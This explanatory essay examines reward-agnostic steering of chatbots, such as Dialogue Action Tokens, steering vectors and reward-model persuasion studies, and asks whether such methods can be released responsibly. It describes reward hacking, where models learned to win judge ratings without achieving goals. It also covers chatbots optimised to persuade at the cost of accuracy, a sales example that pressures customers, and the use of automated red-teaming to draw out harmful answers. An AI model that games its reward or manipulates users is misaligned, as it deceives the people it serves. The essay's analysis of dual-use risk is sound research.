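# General methods for steering chatbots and the risk of misuse: can a technique that optimises any reward be released responsibly?

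## What is a reward-agnostic steering method, and why is it called dual-use?

A reward-agnostic steering method changes how a chatbot behaves and works the same way whatever goal its user supplies. Suppose a program puts a chatbot through thousands of practice conversations, scores each one, and adjusts the chatbot so that later conversations score higher. If the score measures whether a student understood the lesson, the program produces a tutor. If the score measures whether a customer bought something, the same program produces a salesman. If the score measures how many minutes the user stayed online, the program produces a companion that is hard to leave. To switch between these goals, the programmer changes only the few lines of code that compute the score.

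"Reward-agnostic" is a descriptive label rather than an established term. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, use a similar phrase, "purpose-agnostic tools", for alignment methods in general, meaning any techniques for making a model behave as its trainers intend. They argue that nothing in these techniques guarantees good intentions, so the character of the result depends on whoever chooses the values. Researchers who publish a better way to train a chatbot tutor may therefore also be publishing a better way to train a manipulative chatbot salesman. This problem is usually called dual use, although people mean at least three different things by the term.

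### From predicting text to pursuing a score

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. It breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each token from the ones before it, so that the probability of a whole text is a product:

P(x) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × …

A language model generates text by repeatedly choosing a likely next token. Each token's probability depends on the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts.

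A model that has had only its first round of training, on huge quantities of text, continues a passage more readily than it answers a question. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example in which two models receive the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base completed the sentence with George W. Bush, then continued with unrelated text about gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

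Part of that further training is reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts, a reward function scores each one, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Some reward functions fit in a line of code, such as a check on whether a payment arrived. For qualities nobody knows how to express in code, such as tact, developers train a second model, called a reward model, to supply the score.

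Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known procedure of this kind, and Lambert describes it in three steps. Developers first train the language model on questions paired with good answers, until it reliably responds in that form. They then collect human judgements about which of several answers is better, and train a reward model to predict those judgements so that it can score any text. Finally, the language model writes several answers to each of many prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes the better ones more likely. OpenAI's InstructGPT established this recipe in 2022. RLHF is now one stage in a longer sequence, and a newer stage does without the reward model where a program can check the answer directly, as with many mathematics problems.

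In a common notation, the last step of RLHF searches for the parameters θ that maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is the answer that the model π_θ gives to it, r(x, y) is the reward, and E is an average over many prompts and answers. The KL term measures how far the model's probabilities have drifted from those of a saved earlier copy, π_ref, and β sets how strongly that drift is penalised. Developers include this penalty because the reward only approximates what they want, and training that optimises it too hard starts to exploit its flaws. The purpose of the training enters the formula only through r. "Reward-agnostic" means only that the algorithm receives a number and no information about why the number is high.

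The method treats every reward alike, but some rewards are much easier to obtain than others. In this example, the salesman's and the companion's rewards are easy to obtain, because a sale leaves a payment record and a clock can measure time online. The tutor's is harder, because finding out whether a student has understood takes a test. A crude substitute, such as checking whether the student typed "I see", would train the tutor to get students to type those two words.

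Standard RLHF adjusts the language model itself. Steering is usually lighter because it acts on the model's inputs, its internal activity or a small added part. The main model can then stay frozen, meaning its parameters do not change while the developer trains whatever is attached to it. For instance, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) attach a small trained planner to a frozen model in *Dialogue Action Tokens* and take the reward function as given.

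Interventions on a model vary greatly in the resources, expertise and access they require. Ball and Hackemann put filtering a model's original training data at one extreme, since it requires the whole training pipeline, very large computing resources and great expertise, and changes the model fundamentally. Further training of a finished model requires its weights and moderate to high resources. Controls at run time, such as a hidden instruction placed before the user's message, can require almost no resources, but their effect is superficial. A trained attachment to a frozen model falls between the last two, because it typically requires access to the model's internals but leaves most of the parameters unchanged.

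Access to the weights is therefore a practical barrier. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and only let customers send messages to the model. Others publish open weights, which anyone can download, run and modify. An outsider can attach a steering component to such a model without asking anyone.

### What researchers release when they release a method

*Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023), a study of dual use in language technology, gives code, data and models as examples of the artefacts that research produces. Finer distinctions help when discussing a steering method, because "releasing the method" may mean releasing any of six things.

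The idea is to leave the big model alone and train something small to guide it. A capable engineer could work from that sentence alone, with a good deal of trial and error. A paper adds the settings, some of the variants that failed, and evidence that the idea works, which may be the most valuable part to someone deciding whether to try it. Code removes much of the remaining work, and someone who also has open weights and a reward function can start training. The idea, the paper and the code have no built-in goal, unless the authors include their own reward function as an example.

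A trained steering component has a built-in goal. Whoever downloads a component trained for tutoring gets a tutor and must train again to get anything else. If the component works by reading and altering a particular model's internal numbers, it is also of little use with other models. A reward model has a goal too, but in the form of a score. A reward model that scores sales talk cannot sell anything, but someone can use it with a general training program to produce a chatbot that does. A finished chatbot takes the least work to use. If a company runs it on its own servers, the company can also monitor it and switch it off, which nobody can do to a file that thousands of people have already copied.

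The procedure is therefore reward-agnostic, but not everything it produces is. Researchers could publish their code and withhold a reward model for persuasion, which would help people who have a goal but lack a method. They could instead publish the tutor's component and withhold the code that trained it, which would mostly help people who want a tutor.

### Three definitions of dual use

The European Union's export-control law, *Regulation (EU) 2021/821*, defines dual-use items as those usable "for both civil and military purposes". The definition expressly includes software and technology, as well as anything that could help to make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Exporters need authorisation for items on a long list. EUR-Lex's official summary, *dual use export controls*, says the list's categories include nuclear materials, electronics, computers, information security, lasers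 and aerospace.

Being an academic does not exempt a researcher from the EU's export rules, and putting software online for people outside the EU counts as exporting it. *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2021/1700* (2021), the European Commission's guidance for universities and laboratories, explains that many research projects fall outside the rules because they have nothing to do with any listed item. For projects that do involve a listed item, the rules exempt technology that results from "basic scientific research" or is already in the public domain. A researcher who makes listed software public for the first time cannot rely on the public-domain exemption, and may break the law by publishing it.

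A method for steering chatbots does not obviously belong on such a list. Unlisted items can still need authorisation, for example when the authorities tell an exporter that a product may serve a weapons programme, or that a surveillance tool may serve internal repression. But this definition does not cover a chatbot that talks pensioners out of their savings, because it is neither military equipment nor a surveillance tool. Kaffee and colleagues object more generally that the civil-military definition fits only a subset of projects in their field.

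That field is natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language. Its researchers took up the term after *The Social Impact of Natural Language Processing* (Hovy and Spruit, 2016) described dual-use problems as "unintended consequences that negatively affect people's lives". In one of the paper's examples, statistical analysis of style can establish who wrote a historical text but can also unmask a political dissident. In others, software that decodes slang and hidden messages can help a censor, and the techniques used to detect fake reviews can also be used to write them.

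The examples suggest that this definition covers malicious reuse, although Kaffee and colleagues object that it does not. Hovy and Spruit's remark that researchers should notice how others "appropriate NLP technology for their own purposes" suggests the same. When a censor takes over a slang decoder, the censor intends the result but the researcher does not, so the consequence is unintended in the relevant sense. The definition's real weakness is that it is too broad. Hovy and Spruit also count educational software that marks down non-standard language, even though nobody intends that harm.

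*Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation* (Van Miltenburg, 2025) keeps the broader definition in its survey of researchers who work on generating text. The 23 respondents named scams, disinformation and persuasive texts that induce undesirable behaviour, but also the energy that models consume and a loss of variety in language. All of these may deserve attention, but only some involve someone misusing a published method. Withholding the method from that person would not address the energy use.

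Kaffee and colleagues define dual use as "malicious reuse of technical and research artefacts that were developed without harmful intent". This excludes unintended side effects, such as a translation program that handles gender badly because of its data. It also excludes work whose main use is harmful from the start, and they give the example of software that predicts whether offenders will offend again. A tutoring chatbot that explains fractions worse to children who speak a dialect is therefore not a case of dual use, and neither is a program written for swindlers. A swindler who takes the tutor's training program and replaces the score it optimises is putting it to dual use.

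This definition suits a question about release, and "dual use" has this meaning from here on. It has two problems, the first of which concerns governments. Kaffee and colleagues separate violence from "sanction", meaning violence that those in power regard as justified, and they count only the former as harm. Read literally, that could excuse a state that lawfully trains chatbots to suppress criticism of itself. Ball and Hackemann offer a better test for such cases. They count a use as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, or if it serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who cannot see or contest the decision.

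The other borderline case is a chatbot trained to keep people online. A company may train one to earn advertising revenue and leave some users worse off without intending to harm them. The definition excludes this case because it requires malice, even though the company swaps one reward for another exactly as the swindler does.

### Generality, publication and the power to decide

Whether researchers can responsibly release a method that optimises any reward depends on three disputes, and taking a side in one does not commit a person to a side in the others.

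One of van Miltenburg's respondents called it "a ridiculous question" to ask about the negative effects of text generation, since one could ask the same of "matches, a hammer, a kitchen sink". Van Miltenburg replied that academics hold a privileged position and ought to consider what kind of society their work encourages. That is a reason to think about misuse, but it does not answer the respondent's point that if every tool can be abused, the fact that this one can be tells us little about it. A possible answer is that improving a hammer for carpentry hardly makes it a better weapon, whereas improving a method that can raise any score also makes it better at raising whatever score a swindler chooses. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), an analysis of alignment and the dangers of very capable AI, grants that alignment techniques are very general and open to many actors, but holds that they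 add to the risk of misuse by different amounts, depending above all on who is able to misuse them. On that view, generality matters but does not settle the issue by itself.

Lambert's textbook explains RLHF from the beginning and comes with working code, so someone who wants to misuse a chatbot and can follow the book already has one general way to train it towards a chosen reward. Only the additional harm that a new paper makes possible should therefore count against publishing it. That harm could be large if the new method is much cheaper or works where RLHF fails, or it could be almost nothing.

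Finally, the decision to release a method could fall to its authors, their employers, the conferences that accept papers or the governments that write export rules, among others. In practice, an individual researcher very often uploads the code, but Hovy and Spruit thought dual-use problems "hardly addressable on the level of the individual researcher" and called for a concerted effort by the whole field.

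## How does one method turn any reward into behaviour?

Dialogue Action Tokens (DAT), which Li and colleagues published in June 2024, is a method for conversations whose outcome becomes clear only after several exchanges, such as a negotiation or a lesson. RLHF usually scores one answer at a time, so it doesn't reward a concession in the first round that wins the deal in the third. Researchers had trained dialogue systems on whole conversations before, but the systems tended to drift into unintelligible text that scored well. DAT avoids this by freezing the language model and training a small network, the planner, to influence it before each utterance.

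### A conversation as a game

Li and colleagues treat a conversation as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a game in which a player moves repeatedly. The state is the description of the scenario plus everything said so far, and an action is a whole utterance. Each action leads to a new state, which adds the utterance and the other party's reply. A reward function can score the state after any round, and the game ends after a fixed number of rounds. They compare this to chess, except that nobody can write down the rules by which the other party will respond.

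In this form the game is far too large to learn. Llama 2, the language model in the main experiment, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are about 10⁹⁰ possible replies of just 20 tokens. Most of DAT consists of reducing this choice to a few dozen numbers, because the algorithms engineers use to control simulated robots can already handle problems of that size.

### Two invented tokens before every reply

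When it is the chatbot's turn, the frozen model first processes the conversation. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called a vector, and revises these vectors layer by layer. The model predicts the next token from the last token's vector in the final layer, so this vector serves as a summary of the whole conversation. DAT uses this vector, which has 4,096 numbers in Llama-2-7B, as the state.

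The planner turns the summary into an action of 64 numbers. A matrix, W, then expands those 64 numbers into two vectors of the same size as the ones that represent words. DAT places the two vectors in front of the conversation, and the frozen model writes its reply in the ordinary way. In symbols, the chatbot's reply in round n is

q_n ~ f_θ( · | π_φ(g_θ(e)) W ‖ e )

Here e is the conversation so far, g_θ(e) is the summary vector, π_φ is the planner, and ‖ means "placed in front of". The frozen model f_θ assigns a probability to every possible reply, and ~ means the program samples one reply from those probabilities. Without steering, the formula would be q_n ~ f_θ( · | e ).

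The two vectors match no word in the vocabulary, but the model processes them as if they were words. DAT takes this technique from *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021), which starts from the observation that a model is much more likely to write "Obama" when the preceding word is "Barack". The right context can therefore change what a model writes without changing its parameters. Training can set the vectors freely, so they can also provide contexts that no real word provides.

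The matrix is meant to make learning easier, because a planner that produced the two vectors directly would have to choose 8,192 numbers at every turn instead of 64. In the experiment described below, moving the vectors from the front to a point between the scenario and the dialogue roughly halved the chatbot's score. In early trials, using more invented tokens made the language worse.

### Training the planner to change nothing

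A new planner and a new W contain random numbers, and random vectors in front of a conversation would derail the model. The first stage of training, which Li and colleagues call self-cloning, therefore teaches the planner to leave the chatbot's behaviour as it was. They record M ordinary conversations of N rounds each and then minimise

L(φ, W) = − Σᵢ Σⱼ log f_θ( qⱼⁱ | π_φ(g_θ(eⱼⁱ)) W ‖ eⱼⁱ )

The sums run over conversations i and rounds j, and qⱼⁱ is what the chatbot said in that round. The loss is small when the model, with the invented tokens in front, is very likely to say qⱼⁱ. This stage trains only the planner and W, and it uses no reward.

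The resulting chatbot talks as before but has 64 adjustable settings, and small changes to them slightly change its replies. Li and colleagues then freeze W. The same loss could also be used to imitate a better speaker, given a record of that speaker's conversations.

### Training the planner on a reward

In the second stage, the chatbot holds 10,000 conversations of three rounds each. At every turn the program adds random noise to the planner's 64 numbers so that the chatbot tries many variations, and a judge supplies scores. This yields 30,000 records, each containing a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state. The rest of the training uses only these records, which makes it "offline" reinforcement learning.

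A second network, the critic, learns from the records to predict how much reward will follow from taking a given action in a given state. Its prediction for one round should equal the reward received in that round plus a slightly discounted prediction for the rounds that follow. In this way a good result in round three raises the estimated value of the action in round one that led to it. The planner then learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly, using an algorithm called TD3+BC. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, express its central step in one line:

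π = argmax E[ λ Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)² ]

Q(s, π(s)) is the critic's estimate for the action that the planner would choose in state s, and a is the action the chatbot took in the record. The first term pulls the planner towards high predicted reward, and the second penalises it for moving away from the recorded action. The penalty is necessary because the critic was trained only on recorded actions and may greatly overestimate others. Without it, the planner would learn to choose the actions that the critic overestimates. Fujimoto and Gu found that removing the penalty ruined performance on most of their simulated robot tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that TD3+BC also uses the lower of two critics' estimates as a further safeguard.

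The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms. Fujimoto and Gu compute it by dividing a fixed number, 2.5 in their experiments, by the average size of the critic's estimates. This is convenient for a method that must accept any reward, because the reward's units cancel out and a score from 0 to 1 has the same influence as one from 0 to 1,000.

Once training ends, the critic is no longer needed. Li and colleagues ran all their experiments on a single Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics processor, and the reinforcement learning took less than ten minutes once they had the records. Collecting the records took more work, since 10,000 three-round conversations contain 60,000 utterances and a judge has to score them. To save money, the researchers used GPT-3.5 as the judge during training and GPT-4 only for the final test.

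### Changing the reward

The reward enters DAT only as the number r stored in each record. Neither self-cloning nor the random noise that produces the variations uses it. Replacing the reward function leaves the frozen model, W, the planner's design and the TD3+BC equation unchanged. Someone with a new goal could therefore keep the old conversations, have a judge rescore them and repeat only the ten-minute stage, but this would work only if some of those conversations happened to serve the new goal.

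In practice, the settings may still need adjustment. When Li and colleagues applied the method to red-teaming, in which one chatbot tries to get harmful answers from another, they collected 120,000 conversations and converted the judge's yes-or-no verdict into a graded score.

The same equation can produce opposite behaviour under different rewards. In an invented example, a customer asks a shop's chatbot about a warranty for a £40 kettle. To keep the arithmetic short, the conversation lasts one round and the planner's action is a single number. The reward is either the share of questions about the warranty that customers can answer afterwards or the share of customers who buy it.

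| Action | Reply | Understanding | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | "The maker already covers two years. This adds one more for £15." | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0 | "It costs £15 and covers the kettle for three years." | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| +1 | "Most people regret going without it, and the offer ends tonight." | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Suppose that the self-cloned planner outputs 0, that the recorded actions vary evenly around 0, and that the scores change in a straight line between the replies. The critic then learns Q(a) = 0.5 − 0.4a for understanding and Q(a) = 0.5 + 0.4a for sales. The average estimate is 0.5 in both cases, so λ = 2.5 / 0.5 = 5. Leaving out a constant, the planner has to maximise

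- for understanding: 5(0.5 − 0.4a) − a² = 2.5 − 2a − a², which is highest at a = −1;
- for sales: 5(0.5 + 0.4a) − a² = 2.5 + 2a − a², which is highest at a = +1.

The first planner makes the chatbot explain that the customer already has most of the cover, and the second makes it pressure the customer. Their calculations differ by one sign, which comes from the scores.

### The Sotopia experiment

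Li and colleagues tested DAT on Sotopia, a simulated social world that Zhou and Zhu introduced in *SOTOPIA* (2023) to measure how well language models handle social situations. Two models each play a character with a private goal, such as getting a good price or persuading a friend to join a trip. A judge then rates each player on seven dimensions: achieving the goal, being believable, gaining knowledge, keeping secrets, maintaining the relationship, obeying social rules and gaining materially. The overall score is the average of the seven. The highest possible score is about 5.7 rather than 10, partly because players can only lose points on secrets and social rules.

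The frozen model was Llama-2-7B-chat, a small open-weight chatbot from 2023. Its partner in training was an unsteered copy of itself. In the final test it was also paired with Llama-3-8B-instruct, which had not been a partner in training. Each figure below has a 68% confidence interval.

| Player | Llama-2 partner | Llama-3 partner |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat, unsteered | 3.24 ± 0.14 | 3.25 ± 0.14 |
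| Llama-2-7B-chat after self-cloning | 3.24 ± 0.15 | 3.29 ± 0.14 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat with DAT | 3.59 ± 0.13 | 3.73 ± 0.14 |
| GPT-4 | 3.53 ± 0.14 | 3.65 ± 0.12 |

Self-cloning left the score where it was, as it should. The gain from the second stage is probably real. If the intervals are standard errors and the runs are independent, the improvement over the unsteered model is about 1.8 standard errors with the Llama-2 partner and 2.4 with the Llama-3 partner. The lead over GPT-4 is less than half a standard error with either partner, and the intervals overlap almost completely. The paper's claim that DAT surpassed GPT-4 is therefore too strong. Its figures show only that a small model with a planner scored about as well as a much larger one. All the models are now several generations old.

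A later test was less favourable to DAT. *Sotopia-RL* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) applied it to a newer small model, Qwen2.5-7B, as one of several methods compared with the paper's own. With GPT-4o as the partner, the model with DAT scored 8.11 out of 10 on achieving its goal, while GPT-4o scored 8.19. On a harder subset of scenarios, the scores were 6.78 and 6.97.

No humans took part in Li and colleagues' experiment, either as partners or as judges, and the paper says that conclusions about real people would need further testing. *SOTOPIA-π* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) supports that caution. It describes a small model trained on conversations that GPT-4 had rated highly. On the hard scenarios, GPT-4 then gave the trained model 5.71 for achieving its goals, almost as much as the 5.89 it gave a player run by GPT-4. Human raters gave the trained model 4.29 and the GPT-4 player 5.25.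 The gap between GPT-4's ratings and the humans' grew as training went on, which suggests that the small model was partly learning to get high ratings from GPT-4 rather than to achieve its goals. DAT's planner was trained on GPT-3.5's scores and GPT-4's were used only in the test, but two models from the same company may well favour similar responses.

One of the conversations that Li and colleagues reproduce raises the same doubt. Two roommates must divide three books, two hats and a ball. Each has a private list of what the items are worth and tries to collect as many points as possible. Without steering, one roommate proposes an even split and loses patience. With steering, he discusses the value of each item, and the two finally agree to write down a list of values. Li and colleagues describe this as a more thoughtful negotiation and report that both players came closer to their goals.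 But the conversation ends before anyone has said who gets any of the items, so the judge seems to have rewarded it for sounding like a successful negotiation.

### The reward as the bottleneck

To use DAT, a person needs open weights or other access to the model's internals, because the planner reads a vector from inside the model and inserts vectors that cannot be typed as text. They also need a partner for thousands of practice conversations, which can be another language model, and a reward that is practical to compute thousands of times and gives similar conversations similar scores. Li and colleagues describe creating and tuning such a reward as "the real challenge practitioners face".

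Yu and colleagues measured how much the result depends on the reward. They kept the base model and the reinforcement-learning algorithm the same, though the algorithm was not the one DAT uses, and varied only the reward. Before reinforcement learning, their model scored 6.76 on achieving its goal in the hard scenarios. Training that gave every utterance the score of the whole conversation lowered this to 5.61. The score rose to 7.21 when a language model read each finished conversation and estimated how much each utterance had contributed. Adding credit for maintaining the relationship and for gaining knowledge raised it to 7.81. When the language model could read only what came before each utterance, the score fell to 6.69, slightly below where it had been before training.

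In their results, behaviour also followed the reward. Training on the relationship score alone produced a relationship score of 3.61, compared with 2.49 after training on the goal alone. Training on knowledge produced a knowledge score of 6.06, compared with 4.94 after training on the goal alone. However, the rewards overlapped, and the model trained only to maintain relationships achieved its goals slightly more often than the one trained to achieve them. Qualities outside the reward could also suffer. Across the full set of scenarios, the model with the best reward scored −0.61 on keeping secrets, where 0 is perfect, compared with −0.09 before reinforcement learning.

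Even a good reward may improve human ratings less than machine ratings. GPT-4o rated the model trained on the combined reward 0.60 points higher than the one trained on the goal alone, while the difference among human raters was 0.09.

This bottleneck holds back some users more than others. A shop can score its chatbot on sales to real customers, but 10,000 practice conversations with them take time and may lose sales. Simulated customers avoid both problems, but the planner then learns to sell to language models, which may not respond as people do. Unlike a lone swindler, a company that already has millions of users avoids this dilemma, because it can collect real rewards as part of its ordinary business.

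The obstacle is also shrinking. Yu and colleagues found that weaker language models assigned credit to utterances much as GPT-4o did, with correlations above 0.7, so a useful judge doesn't have to be the best model available. They also published their trained reward model, which anyone with a similar social goal can download.

### Earlier and later methods

Guiding a frozen model with something small is an older idea than DAT. In *Plug and Play Language Models*, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) steered GPT-2, an early language model, with whatever classifier the user plugged in. The classifier could be as simple as a list of words about space or politics. Before each new token, the program calculated which change to the model's internal record of the text would raise the classifier's probability for the desired quality, then shifted the record slightly in that direction. Human raters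 found that 51.7% of the steered passages matched the intended topic, compared with 11.1% of the unsteered ones.

The calculation can also run in reverse, to steer text away from what a classifier detects. Dathathri and colleagues did this with a classifier for toxic language and cut toxic output from 63.6% to 4.6% on prompts designed to provoke it. They noted that someone could use the same model to generate toxic language.

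Plug-and-play control works only if the score is differentiable, meaning that the program can calculate how a tiny change inside the model would alter the score. It can therefore use a classifier's score but not a payment record. DAT removes this restriction because its critic learns a differentiable estimate of any score from examples, so the reward can be a judge's verdict, a count of minutes or a bank balance.

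DAT takes its invented tokens from prefix tuning. Li and Liang, who introduced that method, trained one fixed prefix for each task from examples of correct output. They matched full retraining on some tasks while training only 0.1% as many parameters. DAT needs no correct examples. It learns from scores, a practice taken from RLHF, and computes a new prefix before every utterance.

In a later paper, *Controlling Multimodal Conversational Agents with Coverage-Enhanced Latent Actions*, Li, Lang and colleagues (2026) also freeze the part of the system that writes the text. For each token, a separate policy picks one of 128 learned signals instead of one of about 152,000 vocabulary items. This scored 4% better on average than ordinary reinforcement learning across four algorithms. The reward appears in their formula only as a function R, which the user supplies.

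Other methods learn from pairs of answers instead of a reward function. *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (2024) introduced a way to train a single vector for this purpose. Adding the vector to the model's internal activity makes a behaviour more likely, and subtracting it makes the opposite behaviour more likely. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) used this method on Llama 3.1 models, with pairs in which one answer sought a relationship with the user and the other avoided one. The operator of such a chatbot can make it seek or discourage attachment by adding or subtracting the vector.

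Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS), from Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, also trains both directions together but does not treat them as mirror images. For each concept, such as "terms related to apple trees", the authors use 72 pairs of answers to the same questions, one with the concept and one without. Training then minimises

−E[ log σ(Δ⁺) + log σ(Δ⁻) ]

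Δ⁺ measures how strongly the model favours the answer with the concept when the program adds the vector. Δ⁻ measures how strongly it favours the plain answer when the program removes the part of the model's activity that points in the vector's direction. The function σ turns each measure into a number between 0 and 1, and training pushes both towards 1. Training on Δ⁻ teaches the model to leave a concept out rather than express its opposite. If the concept were flattery, the model would learn to stop flattering users, not to insult them.

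RePS vectors scored 0.89 out of 2 for steering Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, on one set of concepts, while vectors from the older two-way method scored 0.22. Subtracting RePS vectors also suppressed concepts in a larger model, scoring 1.03 out of 2. A written instruction did better in both tests.

A trained steering component usually has one built-in goal, but these vectors can be used in either direction. Someone who publishes a vector for removing flattery from a chatbot has also published a vector for adding it, and anyone who downloads it can switch between the two without a reward function, practice conversations or further training. Reversing the behaviour with DAT takes another round of training on a reward with the opposite sign.

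## What has happened when systems were trained towards a different reward?

The chatbot selling kettle warranties in the last section was a hypothetical example, worked out in arithmetic. Researchers have since made the same change to the reward in real systems, and it does alter their behaviour. The experiments also showed two things that the arithmetic did not. A chatbot can become harmful under a reward that nobody chose for a harmful purpose, and a crude reward often produces a system that is of little use to anyone, including people who want to commit fraud.

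### A drug-design program with one term reversed

The simplest case comes from chemistry. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company in North Carolina, looks for drugs against rare diseases with MegaSyn, a program that generates molecules and scores them. The score normally penalises predicted toxicity. In 2020 the company was invited to Spiez CONVERGENCE, a Swiss conference on how new science affects the treaties against chemical and biological weapons, to discuss how someone might misuse such software. The scientists later wrote that "the thought had never previously struck us", according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022).

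To prepare the talk, Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins of the company made the program reward toxicity instead of penalising it. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, this took a bit of programming, public data, a computer from 2015 and less than six hours of running time. The program produced 40,000 molecules. Some were known chemical weapons, and the scoring method predicted that many of the new ones would be even more toxic. Urbina, Ekins and two co-authors published the result in 2022 as a warning.

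The company already had a way of predicting toxicity, which it used to keep its drugs safe, so it only had to reverse the sign to get the new reward. A good reward is usually hard to obtain, but here safety work had already produced one. Dathathri and colleagues had noted the same danger with their classifier for toxic language.

Nobody made any of the molecules, and their toxicity was only predicted. Urbina and Ekins felt uneasy enough to stop before narrowing down the list or testing anything on it. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review of computational drug design, calls such methods "indifferent to the sign of the objective". It adds that the experiment showed how easily someone can redirect a method, but not how toxic the particular molecules are.

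Anyone who wanted to use the list would still have to make a molecule from it and handle the result without being poisoned. In *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design*, the weapons expert Margaret Kosal explains that this takes advanced chemistry, engineering and materials, and is difficult even with known chemicals and harder with new ones, whose properties nobody has studied. Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues (2022), who work at the two Swiss institutions that organise the conference, note in *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* that ways of making the older chemical weapons are already known and partly published, so using a new molecule would be harder.

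Outside experts disagreed about how much the result mattered. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly found theoretical possibilities unworkable in practice. The cancer researcher Elana Fertig thought that a quick supply of candidates could still speed up someone's work. The experiment is strong evidence that a reward can be swapped easily, but it does little to show that the swap led to anything dangerous.

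A sales chatbot produces sales talk that can be used immediately, unlike MegaSyn, which lists molecules that someone would still have to make in a laboratory. How people respond to the sales talk remains uncertain, so it matters a great deal whether an experiment used people or language models playing people.

### Optimising for changed minds

The largest experiment with real people tested political persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults talk to one of 19 language models, each instructed to argue for a fixed position on one of 707 issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with the position on a 100-point scale before and after, and the researchers compared them with a control group who had no such conversation.

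Part of the study introduced a new reward, using about the simplest kind of method that can work with any reward. The researchers used 56,283 of the conversations to train a reward model that predicted, at each point in a conversation, how far the person's opinion would move. A chatbot then wrote at least 12 possible replies at every turn, and the program sent the one with the highest predicted effect. The chatbot's own parameters did not change.

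With two open-weight Llama models, choosing replies in this way moved opinions by a further 2.32 percentage points. The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, had moved opinions by about 6 points and now moved them by about 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, a much larger and more expensive model. With commercial models, which their developers had already trained heavily, the gain averaged only 0.63 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' candidate replies may have been too similar for the reward model's selection to make much difference.

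The reward took no account of truth, and the share of the Llama models' factual claims that an automated fact-checker rated as accurate fell by 2.22 points. The fact-checker was a language model, but its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. The researchers also tried further training without a reward, using about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. This raised accuracy by 4.89 points and had no detectable effect on persuasion.

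The models seem to have become less accurate because they made more claims. They persuaded best when they packed their replies with factual claims, and the conditions that produced the most claims also tended to produce the least accurate ones. When the researchers told the larger Llama model to use made-up information, its claims became less accurate but it persuaded no better.

The researchers also estimated what a chatbot would do if it combined the most persuasive options they had tested. It would move opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for their average set-up. It would make 22.1 factual claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0%. That is six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

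The reward accounts for only part of such figures. Telling a chatbot to argue with facts and evidence, rather than just to be as persuasive as it could, added 2.29 points. That single instruction had about as much effect as a reward model trained on tens of thousands of conversations, and it also lowered accuracy.

The participants were paid volunteers who had to stay for at least two exchanges. Many people might not sit through a dense political argument with a chatbot in their own time, and the study measured survey ratings rather than votes. However, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained at a follow-up a month later.

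Training chatbots to persuade has since become an ordinary line of research. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method called PROBE-RPO. A small model, Qwen3-4B, tries to persuade a larger one that plays a person with a hidden personality and a reason to resist. In one scenario, a hospital's chief medical officer has to persuade a senior doctor to give up a treatment protocol the doctor helped to pioneer.

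After each exchange, the program asks the simulated person three yes-or-no questions, such as whether they feel more open to the proposal than before. It asks them in a copy of the conversation that the persuader never sees, and measures the probability of each answer. The persuader earns a reward whenever "yes" becomes more likely. At the end, it receives a further reward for the final decision and for the quality of its strategy. The trained model won full agreement in 52.5% of 120 new scenarios. Claude Haiku 4.5, the best of the models without this training, did so in 25.8%.

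The trained model usually asked about the other person's concerns, then offered a concrete plan, then asked for a decision, rather than bullying them. Its instructions had recommended asking questions first, but the reward also favoured this approach, because Liu and colleagues had told the simulated people to become more stubborn when someone pressured them or repeated a point. If the simulated people had given in to pressure, the model would presumably have learned to apply it. The result therefore depends on the simulated people as well as the reward, and no one has yet tested it with real people.

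A commercial example, *PersuaRL* (Kirti, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), appeared a month earlier. The project, sponsored by Accenture Labs, used reinforcement learning to make chatbots better at selling motor insurance. For each turn, a small model selects from four specialist models that assess matters such as the customer's mood and intentions, and another model writes the reply. The reward has five parts. Four measure whether the reply follows a suitable persuasion strategy, fits the customer's intention, stays relevant and avoids repetition. The fifth is a language model's assessment of qualities such as persuasiveness and engagement.

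None of the five parts checks whether the chatbot's description of the policy is true. The researchers relied instead on training conversations that people had reviewed for accuracy. Human raters scored a small Llama model's replies 4.36 out of 5 for persuasive effectiveness, compared with 2.46 after ordinary training on the same kind of conversations. However, the raters judged written replies, and no customers took part.

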